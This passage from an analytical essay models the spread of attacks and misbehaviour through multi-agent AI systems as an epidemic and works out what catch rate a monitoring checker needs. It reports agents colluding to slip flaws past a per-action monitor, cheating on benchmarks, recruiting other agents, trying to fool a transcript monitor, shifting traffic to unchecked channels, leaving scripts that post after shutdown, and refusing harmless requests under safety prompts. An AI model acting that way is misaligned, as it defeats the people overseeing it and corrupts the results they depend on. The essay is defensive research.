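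A plain language model does less well. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) found that a model with 12 billion parameters, small enough to run locally, caught about five in six attacks and flagged about one in nine harmless messages. If each attack was a single message, this checker could handle an R0 of up to 6, barely above the 5.5 calculated earlier for the chain experiments with ten contacts. With fixed thresholds, the two models tested differed far more than any combination of models and rules did. Tuning each threshold on sample traffic closed most of the gap. A catch rate measured on one system's traffic may therefore not hold on another's.

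Guard models are trained specifically to recognise harmful text. *CASPIAN* (2026) tested one of them, Meta's Prompt Guard 2, on attacks that spread through agent teams. With the false-alarm rate fixed at 5%, Prompt Guard 2 caught 28% of attacks in teams built with the AutoGen framework and 23% in teams that debated. The paper's own method, which looks at how agents influence one another instead of reading each text separately, caught 87% in AutoGen. These seem to be rates for whole attacks rather than individual messages, because the paper also counts how often each method raised the alarm within five turns (79% for its own method, 20% for Prompt Guard 2). If Prompt Guard 2 did catch 28% of individual messages, it could only contain attacks with an R0 below 1.4.

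| Checker | Scored on | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Highest R0 it could contain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Messages | 99% | about 1% | about 100 |
| 12-billion-parameter model, *Sentinel Agents* | Messages | about 83% | about 11% | about 6 |
| *CASPIAN*, own method | Probably whole attacks | 87% | 5% | unknown |
| Prompt Guard 2, *CASPIAN* | Probably whole attacks | 28% | 5% | unknown |

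### Scores for whole runs

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines both error rates per sequence, such as a conversation or a chain of reasoning steps. An alarm anywhere in a harmful sequence counts as a catch, even at the last step, when the earlier messages would already have reached their readers. The paper therefore separately reports the average delay before a correct alarm. False-alarm rates are also higher per sequence than per message. A rate of 5% per ten-message sequence is about 0.5% per message if the false alarms are independent.

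*INFA-Guard*, whose repairs the previous section described, classifies agents rather than messages. It reports the share of agents that misbehave after each round of conversation, but not a catch rate. When attackers tried to trick GPT-4o-mini agents into misusing their tools, the method reduced the share misbehaving after three rounds from 67.5% to 2.1%. Some of that reduction came from repairing agents, so the catch rate can't be calculated from these figures.

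These results show whether misbehaviour grows from one round to the next, which is closely related to whether R is above 1. The table covers a test in which attackers argued for wrong answers to common-sense questions. It includes Inspector, an older method in which a language model reviews and corrects messages, because it is the closest to the checkers considered here.

| Agents | Defence | Misbehaving after round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
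|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | None | 36% | 50% | 59% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Inspector | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| GPT-4o-mini | *INFA-Guard* | 24% | 23% | 23% |
| Qwen3-235B | None | 50% | 71% | 79% |
| Qwen3-235B | Inspector | 47% | 65% | 76% |
| Qwen3-235B | *INFA-Guard* | 12% | 13% | 13% |

Inspector stopped the growth among GPT-4o-mini agents but hardly slowed it among Qwen agents, although GPT-4o did the reviewing in both cases. Either Inspector caught fewer of the Qwen agents' bad messages, or those agents were more easily persuaded by the ones it missed. The shares include agents that would have answered wrongly anyway, so they overstate the spread somewhat. In a separate comparison of overhead, Inspector read more than twice as much text as the agents, while *INFA-Guard* read only 7% as much.

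*Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring* (Sakib and Das, 2026) scores individual quiz questions. Two small models, Phi-3 and Gemma 2, answered multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity, machine learning and networking, then revised their answers after reading each other's reasoning. A third model, Llama 3.2, also judged the results. Rates calculated from the paper's counts show that this process corrected 56% to 100% of wrong answers, depending on the model and subject, and made 2% to 10% of right answers wrong. These rates can't be used in the threshold formula, because the process doesn't block messages before they are read, but they are more useful for understanding false alarms.

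### Nobody seems to have looked for the threshold

No published experiment seems to have varied a checker's catch rate at each hop and looked for the point where spread dies out. Xie and colleagues fitted a spreading model to their teams, but their defence tests compared policies rather than catch rates. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) came closest, by varying how suspicious an action had to look before a checker blocked it.

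In their test, agents running GPT-5.4 fixed problems in shared software while one compromised agent tried to slip in security flaws. A weaker model, GPT-5 Nano, scored each action and blocked any that reached a set score. The researchers also ran 50 tasks with no attacker to see what the checker would wrongly block.

| Blocking level | Runs where the attack succeeded | False blocks in 50 harmless tasks | Problems fixed in harmless tasks |
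|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 72% | 0 | 55.5% |
| 0.9 | 30% | 3 | 59.5% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 10 | 58.0% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 27 | 52.0% |

Attack success fell gradually as the checker became stricter, but this isn't evidence against a threshold, because a run counted as a successful attack if even one agent carried out the harmful action. An attack could therefore succeed without the compromised agent affecting any others.

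A real test would need a large team of agents, several hops and a known R0. A first attempt wouldn't need a working checker. Researchers could delete a random share of the harmful messages and see whether large outbreaks disappear near the predicted threshold. If R0 is 4, that threshold is 75%, so they could try deleting 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. This would test the network theory but not the assumption that a real checker's misses are independent.

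Hagag and colleagues also found that when two agents colluded, their attacks succeeded in 30% of runs with or without the same checker. Each agent's actions looked harmless separately and created a flaw only in combination, so the checker, which judged one action at a time, found almost nothing to block. Its effective catch rate for this kind of attack was apparently close to zero, however strict it was with the other kind.

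### What false alarms cost

False alarms are the reason not to choose the strictest possible checker. R doesn't account for them because it depends only on the catch rate. If a task passes through ten agents and a checker wrongly stops 2% of harmless messages, the checker interrupts 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, of harmless runs. The table gives calculated figures for other rates, assuming independent false alarms.

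| False-alarm rate | Harmless runs interrupted, 10 checks | 100 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 11% (one in nine) | 69% | almost all |

Most alarms will also be wrong if harmful messages are rare. Suppose a system sends 100,000 messages a day, of which one in 1,000 is harmful, and the checker has a catch rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. The checker catches 95 harmful messages but also stops 999 harmless ones, so only about 9% of its alarms are right. At two minutes per alarm, a person would need about 36 hours to review a day's alarms.

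The base rate is the share of messages that are harmful, and it is usually much higher in test sets than it would be in a working system. The next table shows the calculated share of alarms that would be right for the two checkers scored on messages.

| Base rate | Shi and colleagues | *Sentinel Agents* |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 8 | 98% | 82% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 0.1% |

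Even if 98% of a checker's alarms are correct in testing, 91% could therefore be wrong in use, with both error rates unchanged. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the false-alarm rate has to be about 0.1% for half the alarms to be correct.

The quiz results show how this can make a system worse. Gemma 2 initially got 9 of 98 networking questions wrong. After reading Phi-3's reasoning, it corrected 5 of those but changed 6 of its 89 right answers to wrong ones. If it corrected and introduced errors at the same rates, revision would have helped only if more than about 11% of the original answers had been wrong. In cybersecurity, Phi-3 initially got 40% of the questions wrong, and the same process corrected 20 answers and made one right answer wrong.

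A checker can also look effective just by blocking many answers. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested a monitor that withheld an agent's answer after signs of trouble, such as repeated tool errors. It withheld a third of GPT-4o-mini's answers, and the share of tasks with a wrong answer fell from 56% to 33%. Withholding the same number at random would have lowered it to 37%, so most of the improvement came from answering less often. One of the monitor's rules withheld answers containing numbers that hadn't appeared in any tool result. Only 24% of its alarms were right, compared with the 56% expected from flagging answers at random, partly because it reacted to list numbering and parts of dates.

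Random blocking would lower R too. At R0 = 4, a program that deleted 75% of all messages without reading them would bring the system to the threshold, but the agents could hardly work. Any report of reduced spread should therefore also state the share of harmless messages that got through.

### Making false alarms cheaper

In the software test by Hagag and colleagues, the strictest setting wrongly blocked at least one action in 14 of the 50 harmless tasks. All 50 still ran to completion, because agents tried another approach after a block. The small differences in how many problems the agents fixed could be due to chance. A false alarm therefore doesn't have to make a task fail, at least when the checker only blocks an action and the agent can try again.

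However, retries also help an affected agent get messages through. If it can reword a blocked message and resend it twice, and each check is independent, a 95% catch rate per attempt falls to 0.95³, or about 86%, for the message as a whole. That would no longer be enough at R0 = 10. Limiting retries, or treating repeated blocks as a warning about the agent, would reduce this problem.

If a system isolates agents that trigger alarms, a developer can reduce the harm from false alarms by blocking every flagged message but isolating the sender only after its second alarm. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, a harmless agent that sends ten messages has about a 10% chance of triggering at least one alarm but only about a 0.4% chance of triggering two or more.

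Waiting for a second alarm gives an affected agent more time to affect others. With 4.2 new agents affected per unchecked round, the isolation formula from the previous section shows the required catch rate rising from 81% to 89%. A checker that catches 95% still meets this requirement, so waiting may be worthwhile. The 0.4% figure is probably too optimistic, though, because false alarms cluster. The 27 false blocks in the software test affected only 14 tasks, compared with about 21 if they had been scattered at random.

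Combining two checkers also involves a tradeoff between catching more and raising fewer false alarms. Suppose the two independent 70% checkers from earlier each wrongly stop 2% of harmless messages. If either can block a message, together they catch 91% but wrongly stop about 4% of harmless messages. If both must agree, they wrongly stop only 0.04% but catch just 49%. Because false alarms add up when any checker can block a message, *Sentinel Agents* recommends letting only a few very precise rules block messages by themselves and leaving the other decisions to the language model.

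Alarms also become more reliable during an outbreak, because a larger share of messages is harmful. With the 95% checker described above, about 11 messages in every 1,000 raise an alarm on a normal day, and one of those alarms is right. If an outbreak makes 10% of messages harmful, there are 104 alarms, and 95 are right. A developer could therefore use a sudden rise in alarms as a reason to pause the whole system, even if most individual alarms aren't worth checking by hand. The pause might come too late to prevent the outbreak, but it could still limit the damage.

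### Making agents more suspicious

Some defences work inside the agents instead of between them, and these can make agents refuse harmless requests. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. Once normal work had begun, they sent one agent a malicious message designed to make the team mix chemicals that would explode. They tested five OpenAI models from 2024 or earlier and ran each combination of model and defence 36 times.

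Two of the defences were general safety instructions. The passive version told agents to beware of suspicious messages, and the active version also told them to counteract the spread. The other two, which the researchers call vaccines, were false memories of receiving a different malicious request, such as one to send away the laboratory's microscope. In one, the agent remembered only refusing the request, and in the other it also remembered warning the other agents. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave agents odd but harmless instructions and counted how often they complied.

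| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Odd but harmless instructions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The safety instructions prevented nearly half of the explosions but made agents refuse many more harmless requests. The effect was strongest in the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Both sets of instructions raised its safety score from 81% to 100%, but its acceptance of odd requests fell from 92% to 26% with the passive instructions and 17% with the active ones. The instructions lowered both scores for GPT-3.5.

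On average, the vaccines gave similar protection with no measurable loss of cooperation, so the trade-off is not inevitable. Results varied between models, though, and the passive vaccine gave GPT-4o mini no protection. Peigné and colleagues chose requests that were likely to arouse suspicion, so the loss in ordinary work would be smaller than the table shows. If one in twenty harmless messages were as odd as these, the passive instructions would add about 1.7 percentage points to the share of harmless messages that agents refuse. That is still close to the 2% false-alarm rate that interrupts 18% of ten-hop runs.

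### Can a network be both useful and contained?

Agents need to communicate to be useful, but every link also gives misbehaviour another way to spread. In Niu and colleagues' 32-agent model, agents that are individually right 65% of the time need at least 16 contacts each for a majority vote to be right 90% of the time. With 14 contacts, the vote's calculated accuracy is 88.7%.

With k contacts per agent and a chance q of adopting the claim, R is 0.12 × q × k. At k = 16, R is below 1 only if q is below 1/(0.12 × 16), or about 0.52. An uneven network that also averages 16 contacts can't have a higher limit on q, because the spectral radius of a network with two-way links is never lower than its average number of links per agent. Giving some agents more than 16 contacts only raises R.

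At q = 2/3, no network meets both requirements, but the shortfall is fairly small. Agents can have at most 12 contacts without crossing the threshold, and a vote with 12 contacts is still right 87% of the time. Whether any network can meet both requirements therefore depends heavily on the exact target.

A checker makes more contacts safe. With a catch rate s, the number of contacts has to satisfy

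16 ≤ k < 1/[0.12 × q × (1 − s)].

At q = 2/3, no number of contacts meets both requirements until the catch rate passes the 22% calculated earlier. The table shows the calculated numbers that meet both.

| Chance of adopting (q) | No checker | s = 25% | s = 50% | s = 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 16 to 24 | 16 to 31 | 16 to 31 | 16 to 31 |
| 2/3 | none | 16 only | 16 to 24 | 16 to 31 |
| 1 | none | none | 16 only | 16 to 31 |

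This network could work even with agents that believe everything they receive, if a checker catches just over 48% of harmful messages. In the most accurate arrangement, all 32 agents read one another, and their vote is right about 96% of the time. At q = 2/3, this arrangement needs a checker that catches about 60% of harmful messages.

The analysis so far leaves out false alarms, which remove some of the answers agents need for the vote. If the checker blocks right and wrong answers equally often, agents need extra contacts to replace the missing answers, and this raises R. These are the calculated requirements at q = 2/3.

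| False-alarm rate | Contacts needed for 90% accuracy | Required catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16 | 22% |
| 1% | 17 | 26% |
| 10% | 19 | 34% |
| 20% | 21 | 40% |

Even a false-alarm rate of 20% leaves a usable range here, because a vote still works when some answers are missing. The ten-hop calculation shows that missing answers do more damage in a chain, where every agent depends on the one before it. A checker that blocked harmful and harmless messages equally often would never create a usable range, because it would reduce useful and harmful communication in the same proportion.

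The vote also assumes that agents make independent mistakes. The earlier evidence on shared errors suggests that agents running on similar models would often be wrong together. More contacts would then improve accuracy less, and the 90% target might be impossible to reach with any number of contacts. A checker that only blocks harmful messages couldn't supply the missing accuracy, which has to come from agents that know different things.

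## Where does the comparison with disease fail?

The formula for the required catch rate treats misbehaviour as an infection that can circulate indefinitely, can spread through a single contact and comes only from other affected agents. It also assumes that those agents don't plan. Any of these assumptions can be false for AI agents, in which case the formula overestimates the accuracy needed in some systems and greatly underestimates it in others.

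### Pipelines

Many agent systems are pipelines, in which work passes from one agent to the next and never comes back. The spectral radius of such a network is zero, so there is no threshold. Spread always ends at the last agent, even without a checker, so a developer needs to know how likely an error is to reach that agent.

The probability that an error reaches the final agent along a single path is the transmission probability times the miss rate, multiplied over every link. If several paths lead to the final agent, the sum of their probabilities is an upper limit on the risk, because two paths can deliver the same error. Suppose one agent writes to five others, each of those writes to the same five reviewers, and every reviewer writes to a final agent. That makes 25 paths of three links each. The table shows calculated values for p = 0.4.

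| Catch rate | Sum over paths | Chance that the final agent adopts the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.6 | 69% |
| 50% | 0.2 | 16% |
| 75% | 0.025 | 2.4% |

The risk falls smoothly as the catch rate rises, with no sudden change at 50%, the required catch rate that the simple formula gives for an early-stage R0 of 2. The fall is steep because the miss rate is multiplied in at every link, so a 50% checker cuts the sum to an eighth. It is this steep only if misses are independent. If the checker always catches the same half of errors and never catches the other half, the risk at a 50% catch rate is 35% instead of 16%.

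The formula understates the risk in a simple chain. When each agent has only one reader, R0 can't exceed 1, so the formula implies that no checker is needed. But at p = 0.92, the value fitted to the layered team described earlier, an error would survive four hops about 72% of the time. Cutting that to 5% would take a checker that catches about 49% of harmful messages. In a wide pipeline with few stages, the formula can overstate the risk, because spread soon ends at the last stage even if R is well above 1.

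Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, tested whether measurements of single agents can predict errors in the final answer. They ran each question with and without a planted error, and a language model scored how much each agent's input and output differed between the two runs. They used these scores to estimate how each agent combines its inputs and how strongly its output reacts. They then multiplied the estimates along every path and added the results. They treated each round of a debate or feedback loop as a separate stage, which turns any job with a fixed number of rounds into a pipeline.

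The test covered six team designs and three Qwen models. The predicted ranking of conditions by how strongly errors affected the final answer had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking, compared with 0.47 for a simpler method that ignored the steps between the planted error and the final answer. The predicted sizes of the effects improved much less, with average errors of 0.22 to 0.24 compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for the simpler method. Yu and colleagues' method is therefore better for choosing between designs than for estimating the size of the risk. It needs about 100 measurements per agent for fairly stable estimates, which many developers could collect. The study measured changes in content rather than the chance of adoption, and it didn't vary a checker's catch rate. In its model, though, a checker on a link should simply reduce that link's contribution.

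Errors can also shrink without a checker. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, had up to three models answer a question in turn, each seeing the earlier answers. A score for unsupported and false claims fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the third. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the later agents seem to have removed some true content along with the false. A virus doesn't usually weaken by passing through three people, but a factual mistake may well do so if each agent tries to improve the text.

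### Ideas that need several sources

Some claims persuade a reader only after several agents have repeated them. Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, studied agents that adopt something once a certain fraction of their contacts have adopted it. If that fraction is 20%, an agent with five contacts adopts as soon as one of them does, but an agent with six contacts needs two. In a large random network, a single initial adopter can reach nearly everyone if each agent has five contacts, but persuades nobody else if each has six. In the epidemic formula, the extra contact would raise R0.

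Spread from a single seed now depends on the agents that one contact can tip. If v(k) is the chance that an agent with k contacts is one of them, large cascades are possible when

⟨k(k − 1) v(k)⟩/⟨k⟩ > 1.

This is the earlier formula for R0 with v(k) in place of p. Because v(k) falls as k rises, hubs, which spread a disease fastest, are the hardest agents to tip here. Watts found that uneven numbers of contacts made large cascades less likely. In densely connected networks, cascades were rare but could be enormous, and the seeds that caused them looked no different beforehand from those that did not.

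Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, call this complex contagion and stress that it requires several sources, not just several exposures. One persistent sender can eventually succeed alone if each exposure has a small chance of working, but in a complex contagion it can't, however often it repeats the message. People may want several sources because a surprising story is more credible when different people tell it, or because joining in is less risky when others already have. The two kinds of spread can look the same in their overall growth, since both often start slowly, speed up and level off.

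Centola and Macy also found that links between distant parts of a network, which speed up a disease, can slow complex contagion, because a single link rarely delivers enough sources. But *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) shows that such links speed up the spread if people sometimes adopt with fewer sources than they normally need. Language models choose their words partly at random, so I expect agents to sometimes do the same.

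Agents may also be easier than people to fool about how many sources they are hearing from. On the July message board, any agent could post under any name, so a single affected agent could have posed as five. One agent did impersonate another by accident.

In the word game described earlier, Passaro and colleagues also measured how many agents it takes to overturn an agreed word. They used policies extracted from four models instead of running the models live. Each policy gives the probability of choosing each of two words for every possible memory of the last five interactions. Of the 10,000 agents, some were committed to one word and always used it, while the rest started out using the other. The critical share is the smallest share of committed agents that flipped the population in at least half of the runs.

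| Where the committed agents sit | Median critical share, very uneven network | Median critical share, fairly even network |
|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 3% | 6% |
| Random positions | 16% | 13% |
| Agents with few contacts | 35% | 15% |

Results varied widely around the medians. With the policy from Llama 3.1 70B, between 1 and 32 committed agents out of 10,000 were enough to overturn the less favoured word in six of nine word pairs, which is close to ordinary contagion. At the other extreme, some conventions changed only when every agent was committed. For most models, a freely mixing population was harder to tip than a sparse network. With Phi-4, for example, the median critical share was 26% to 29% when agents mixed freely and 10% to 13% when each had four contacts. Testing agents in one freely mixing group could therefore overstate how robust a real deployment is.

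Hubs matter here for a different reason than in an epidemic. They may be hard to tip, but they are very effective at tipping others if they are committed from the start, so it makes sense to check what they send as well as what they receive. A checker may still find nothing wrong, because the attack that Passaro and colleagues describe needs only ordinary, harmless messages from agents that never change their minds.

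A checker that can recognise the claim is more effective against this kind of spread than the simple formula implies. Suppose each agent reads ten randomly chosen agents per round and repeats a claim in the next round only if at least three copies get past the checker. These are the calculated shares of agents that must already be repeating the claim for it to spread further.

| Catch rate | Share needed for the claim to grow |
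|---|---|
| 0% | 13% |
| 25% | 22% |
| 50% | 55% |
| Above 53% | the claim dies out from any starting share |

A reader adopts the claim only if the checker misses it three times, instead of once. When the claim is rare, a checker that catches it half the time therefore cuts adoption about eightfold, while the simple formula predicts only a twofold cut.

If readers respond to the fraction of messages that support a claim, as in Watts's model, the checker's effect also depends on which other messages it removes. A checker that blocked harmful and harmless messages equally often would leave that fraction unchanged on average, so it would achieve very little. In an ordinary epidemic, such random blocking would still lower R.

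The simple formula therefore overestimates the catch rate needed, but a test based on it can make a network look safer than it is. In the example with ten contacts, a developer who planted the claim with one agent at a time would measure an R0 of zero every time. Yet if 1,500 of the 10,000 agents started with the claim, it could still spread to most of the others.

### Common causes

Copies of one model can misbehave in the same way without any contact, because they share the same weights and often the same instructions and tasks. This can look very much like contagion. Suppose 30% of agents have impossible tasks and half of those agents cheat, while only 1% of the others do. Suppose also that each agent reads output only from agents with the same kind of task, and that no agent influences another. An agent whose contact cheats would then have a 48% chance of cheating, compared with 10% if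 the contact doesn't cheat.

The order in which two agents start cheating doesn't show whether one influenced the other, because they rarely start at the same moment, so one will seem to have led. A developer who mistook the 38-point difference for the transmission probability would calculate an R0 of 3.8 for ten contacts and a required catch rate of 74%, but even a perfect checker would prevent no cheating.

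Most systems will have some of both. Below the threshold, the total number of affected agents is the number of seeds divided by 1 − R. A hundred affected agents could therefore come from 10 seeds at R = 0.9 or from 80 seeds at R = 0.2. Stopping every harmful message would cut the total to 10 in the first case but only to 80 in the second. Here the simple formula makes the system look safer than it is, because it counts misbehaviour that never travelled in a message as something the checker prevents.

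When Yu and colleagues planted a factual error in a single agent's input, the average accuracy of the six team designs fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points, depending on the model. When they planted it in the agents' shared input, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points. One team in which all the agents read one another dropped from 38% to 8%. Many agents already have an error like this before they exchange any messages, so checkers between agents would come too late, and the shared input itself needs checking.

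The July message board probably involved both mechanisms. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one model, and many had impossible tasks. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be exploited in the intended way. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had set up a different message board several hours before the main one, and that the founder of the main board didn't know about it. Blocking messages on the older board would therefore not have prevented the newer one. Wu and colleagues note that so many agents could also have found the same board through common inputs, independent discovery or an unknown channel, and that their convergence alone isn't enough to tell which.

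The attack on Hugging Face looks more like contagion. Participation rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90% after one of them confirmed a way to read files on the company's servers. At least one agent wrote in its reasoning that it should switch to the attack because of this discovery. A checker that removed the discovery from the board might have slowed the attack considerably, although other agents could have made the same discovery later.

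The opposite mistake is also possible. The founder of the main board concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time, apparently without realising how much its own message had inspired them.

The cleanest way to separate the two causes is to hide the board from a random half of the agents and compare how often each half misbehaves. If the rates are about the same, the remedy is to change the model, the instructions or the tasks, and a better checker would be a waste of money.

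### Shared boards and memory

A patient who recovers or goes into isolation usually stops spreading the disease. A post on a board or a note in shared memory remains readable by other agents after its author has stopped, much as the Marek's disease virus persists in dust.

When many agents read the same item, each of the checker's errors can also affect many readers at once. Suppose each affected agent writes one post, 100 agents read it, 5% of readers adopt it, and the checker catches 70% of harmful posts. R is 1.5 whether the checker inspects each post once or makes a separate, independent check for every reader. But the calculated chance that a seed takes off is 17% with one check per post and 58% with separate checks. With one check per post, the spread comes in fewer, larger bursts because each check blocks or passes the post for all 100 readers.

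Persistence matters more, because it undermines isolation. With pk = 4.2 new agents affected per unchecked round, a checker that isolates the sender at the first catch has to catch 81% of harmful messages. That figure assumes that each message is read only in the round when the agent sends it. If every missed item instead stays up for T rounds and keeps finding new readers, the required catch rate becomes

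s = pkT/(1 + pkT).

| How long a missed item stays up | Required catch rate |
|---|---|
| 1 round | 81% |
| 10 rounds | 97.7% |
| 100 rounds | 99.8% |
| Until the checker first catches the author | 83% |

When items stay up for ten rounds, isolating an agent is barely better than blocking its messages and letting it run for ten rounds. The last row assumes that the system deletes everything an agent has written as soon as the checker catches that agent once. This recovers nearly all the benefit of isolation and requires only a record of who wrote what. Scanning old posts again would also help, but only if the checker has a new chance of catching what it missed before.

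Ideas on the July board did outlast the agents that posted them. On 9 July, some agents found a way to learn how the benchmark scored their work. Just before submitting, they set up scripts that would send information to the board when the scoring program ran. These scripts could post after the agent that wrote them had stopped running, so shutting down an agent doesn't necessarily stop its messages. The technique largely fell out of use until another agent read the early reports and assigned others to revive it. Later, a new set of agents found the board and adopted the first group's method of signing messages, according to Wijk and colleagues.

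Shared storage can connect agents that never run at the same time. Wu and colleagues found that the scoring software for SWE-bench Pro, a coding test, reused one workspace for separate attempts at the same task, and they confirmed that one attempt could overwrite another's files. They also cite web-browsing tests where separate sessions use the same accounts on the same websites. A network diagram of the agents running at one moment would omit these links. Where storage persists, the simple formula underestimates the danger unless R0 includes every later reader.

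### Agents that respond

Epidemic models can include people who change their behaviour, but an agent, unlike a virus, can choose whom to infect. On the July board, one coordinating agent appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and urged them to run experiments that could ruin their own tasks. Some recruiters argued that such agents had nothing to lose because they had no chance of a good score.

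The average transmission probability is misleading when affected agents can choose the most willing targets. Suppose 10% of agents adopt a misbehaviour with probability 0.9 and the rest with probability 0.1, so the average is 0.18. If each affected agent contacts ten others at random, R0 is 1.8 and the required catch rate is 44%. If it can pick ten willing agents instead, R0 is 9 and the required catch rate is 89%.

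Agents can also move to channels without a checker. OpenAI estimates that at least 95% of the unauthorised communication through its package store was on the main board. Agents passed the rest through other folders, the property fields of stored files, and requests for pages with made-up names. A perfect checker on 95% of the traffic could contain an R0 of up to 20. If the checker led agents to move a fifth of that traffic to unchecked channels, coverage would fall to 76% and the checker could contain an R0 of only about 4.2. Measuring coverage before installing a checker may therefore overstate how much traffic it will cover.

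Selection favours messages that get past a checker, but agents can also work out deliberately how to evade one. The July agents believed that a model would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, and they put a lot of work into fooling it, although OpenAI used no such model. More than 15% of the main coordinator's assignments were about how to manipulate transcripts. Agents also pooled what they learned, so one agent's failed attempt could help hundreds of others.

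A checker that tells senders when it has blocked a message makes it easier for them to find wording that gets through. If each new wording has an independent 5% chance of getting through, 50 attempts have a 92% chance of producing at least one that works. Once agents share that wording, the checker's catch rate for it could be close to zero. No fixed catch rate can serve as the threshold when agents adapt like this. The developer has to find and block new methods faster than the agents invent and share them.

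Agents can also warn one another, as some did in the chain experiments, and this can make the simple formula overestimate R. If half of an affected agent's readers have already received a warning that works, R is halved even before any checking. But agents can also use warnings to protect a bad project. When one agent on the July board tried to crash and reset its environment and never returned, the others told everyone not to repeat the attempt. They were protecting their own runs, and the cheating continued.

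### Checkers that believe what they read

A language-model checker has to read the same persuasive text as the agents it protects. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the July transcripts and found that it often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. They couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them, since copies of the same model had taken part in the incident. They thought different prompts could partly solve some of these problems. The model was writing long reports on complicated events, so a checker answering a simple yes-or-no question might be less vulnerable.

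The greatest danger is a checker that keeps its context from one message to the next. Suppose each harmful message has a 1% chance of compromising the checker, and that a compromised checker lets everything through. After 100 harmful messages, the chance that the checker is compromised is about 63%. A 95% catch rate measured on a fresh checker is then a poor guide to the performance of the one in use. If the checker can also write to the agents, it becomes a hub connected to all of them.

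Starting the checker afresh for each message and letting it return only "allow" or "block" would prevent most of this. But a checker with no memory can't recognise a file that agents have split into hundreds of pieces, or two agents whose actions are harmful only in combination. A developer could use one checker without memory to make the immediate decisions and a second with memory to look for patterns across messages. The second checker would have no power to release a message that the first had blocked.

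### R0 as something to measure

A defender of the comparison can reply that R0 doesn't have to come from a simple formula. Wu and colleagues treat it as a quantity to estimate for each deployment, and say it can't be calculated from the harm rates in their one-step tests. A developer could instead follow real chains of spread and count how many further agents each affected agent affects. That count would include the effects of warnings, long-lived posts and recruitment, even if no one had modelled them.

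For systems that mix several models, the formula for R0 extends to a matrix, with an entry for spread from each model to itself and to every other model. R0 is the spectral radius of this matrix. Suppose that an affected agent of type A affects on average 0.5 A agents and 2 B agents, while an affected B agent affects 0.5 A agents and 0.1 B agents. Spread would die out in a system of either type alone. In a system with both types, the calculated R0 is 1.32, and a checker has to catch 24% of harmful messages to stop the spread. A developer who tested each model only with copies of itself would miss this risk.

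I find this reply convincing for many systems, but it doesn't cover every failure. In a pipeline, the number of agents affected at each stage is still worth measuring, but no single R0 describes the spread. When an agent needs to get an idea from several sources before adopting it, the developer has to vary the number of seeds, because the idea may not spread in any test with one seed. Common causes are the hardest to deal with, because the developer has to tell copies from independent inventions to count them correctly. Suppose 50 agents misbehave and 20 of them seem to have started independently. Below the threshold, R is 1 − 20/50 = 0.6. If ten of the apparent copies were also independent, R is only 0.4, and a perfect checker would leave 30 affected agents instead of 20.

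An estimate also goes out of date as agents adapt. Measuring R without a checker and multiplying by the miss rate assumes that agents keep using the same channels and wording once the checker is running. Measuring R again after installing the checker, and including the channels it doesn't cover, would be safer.
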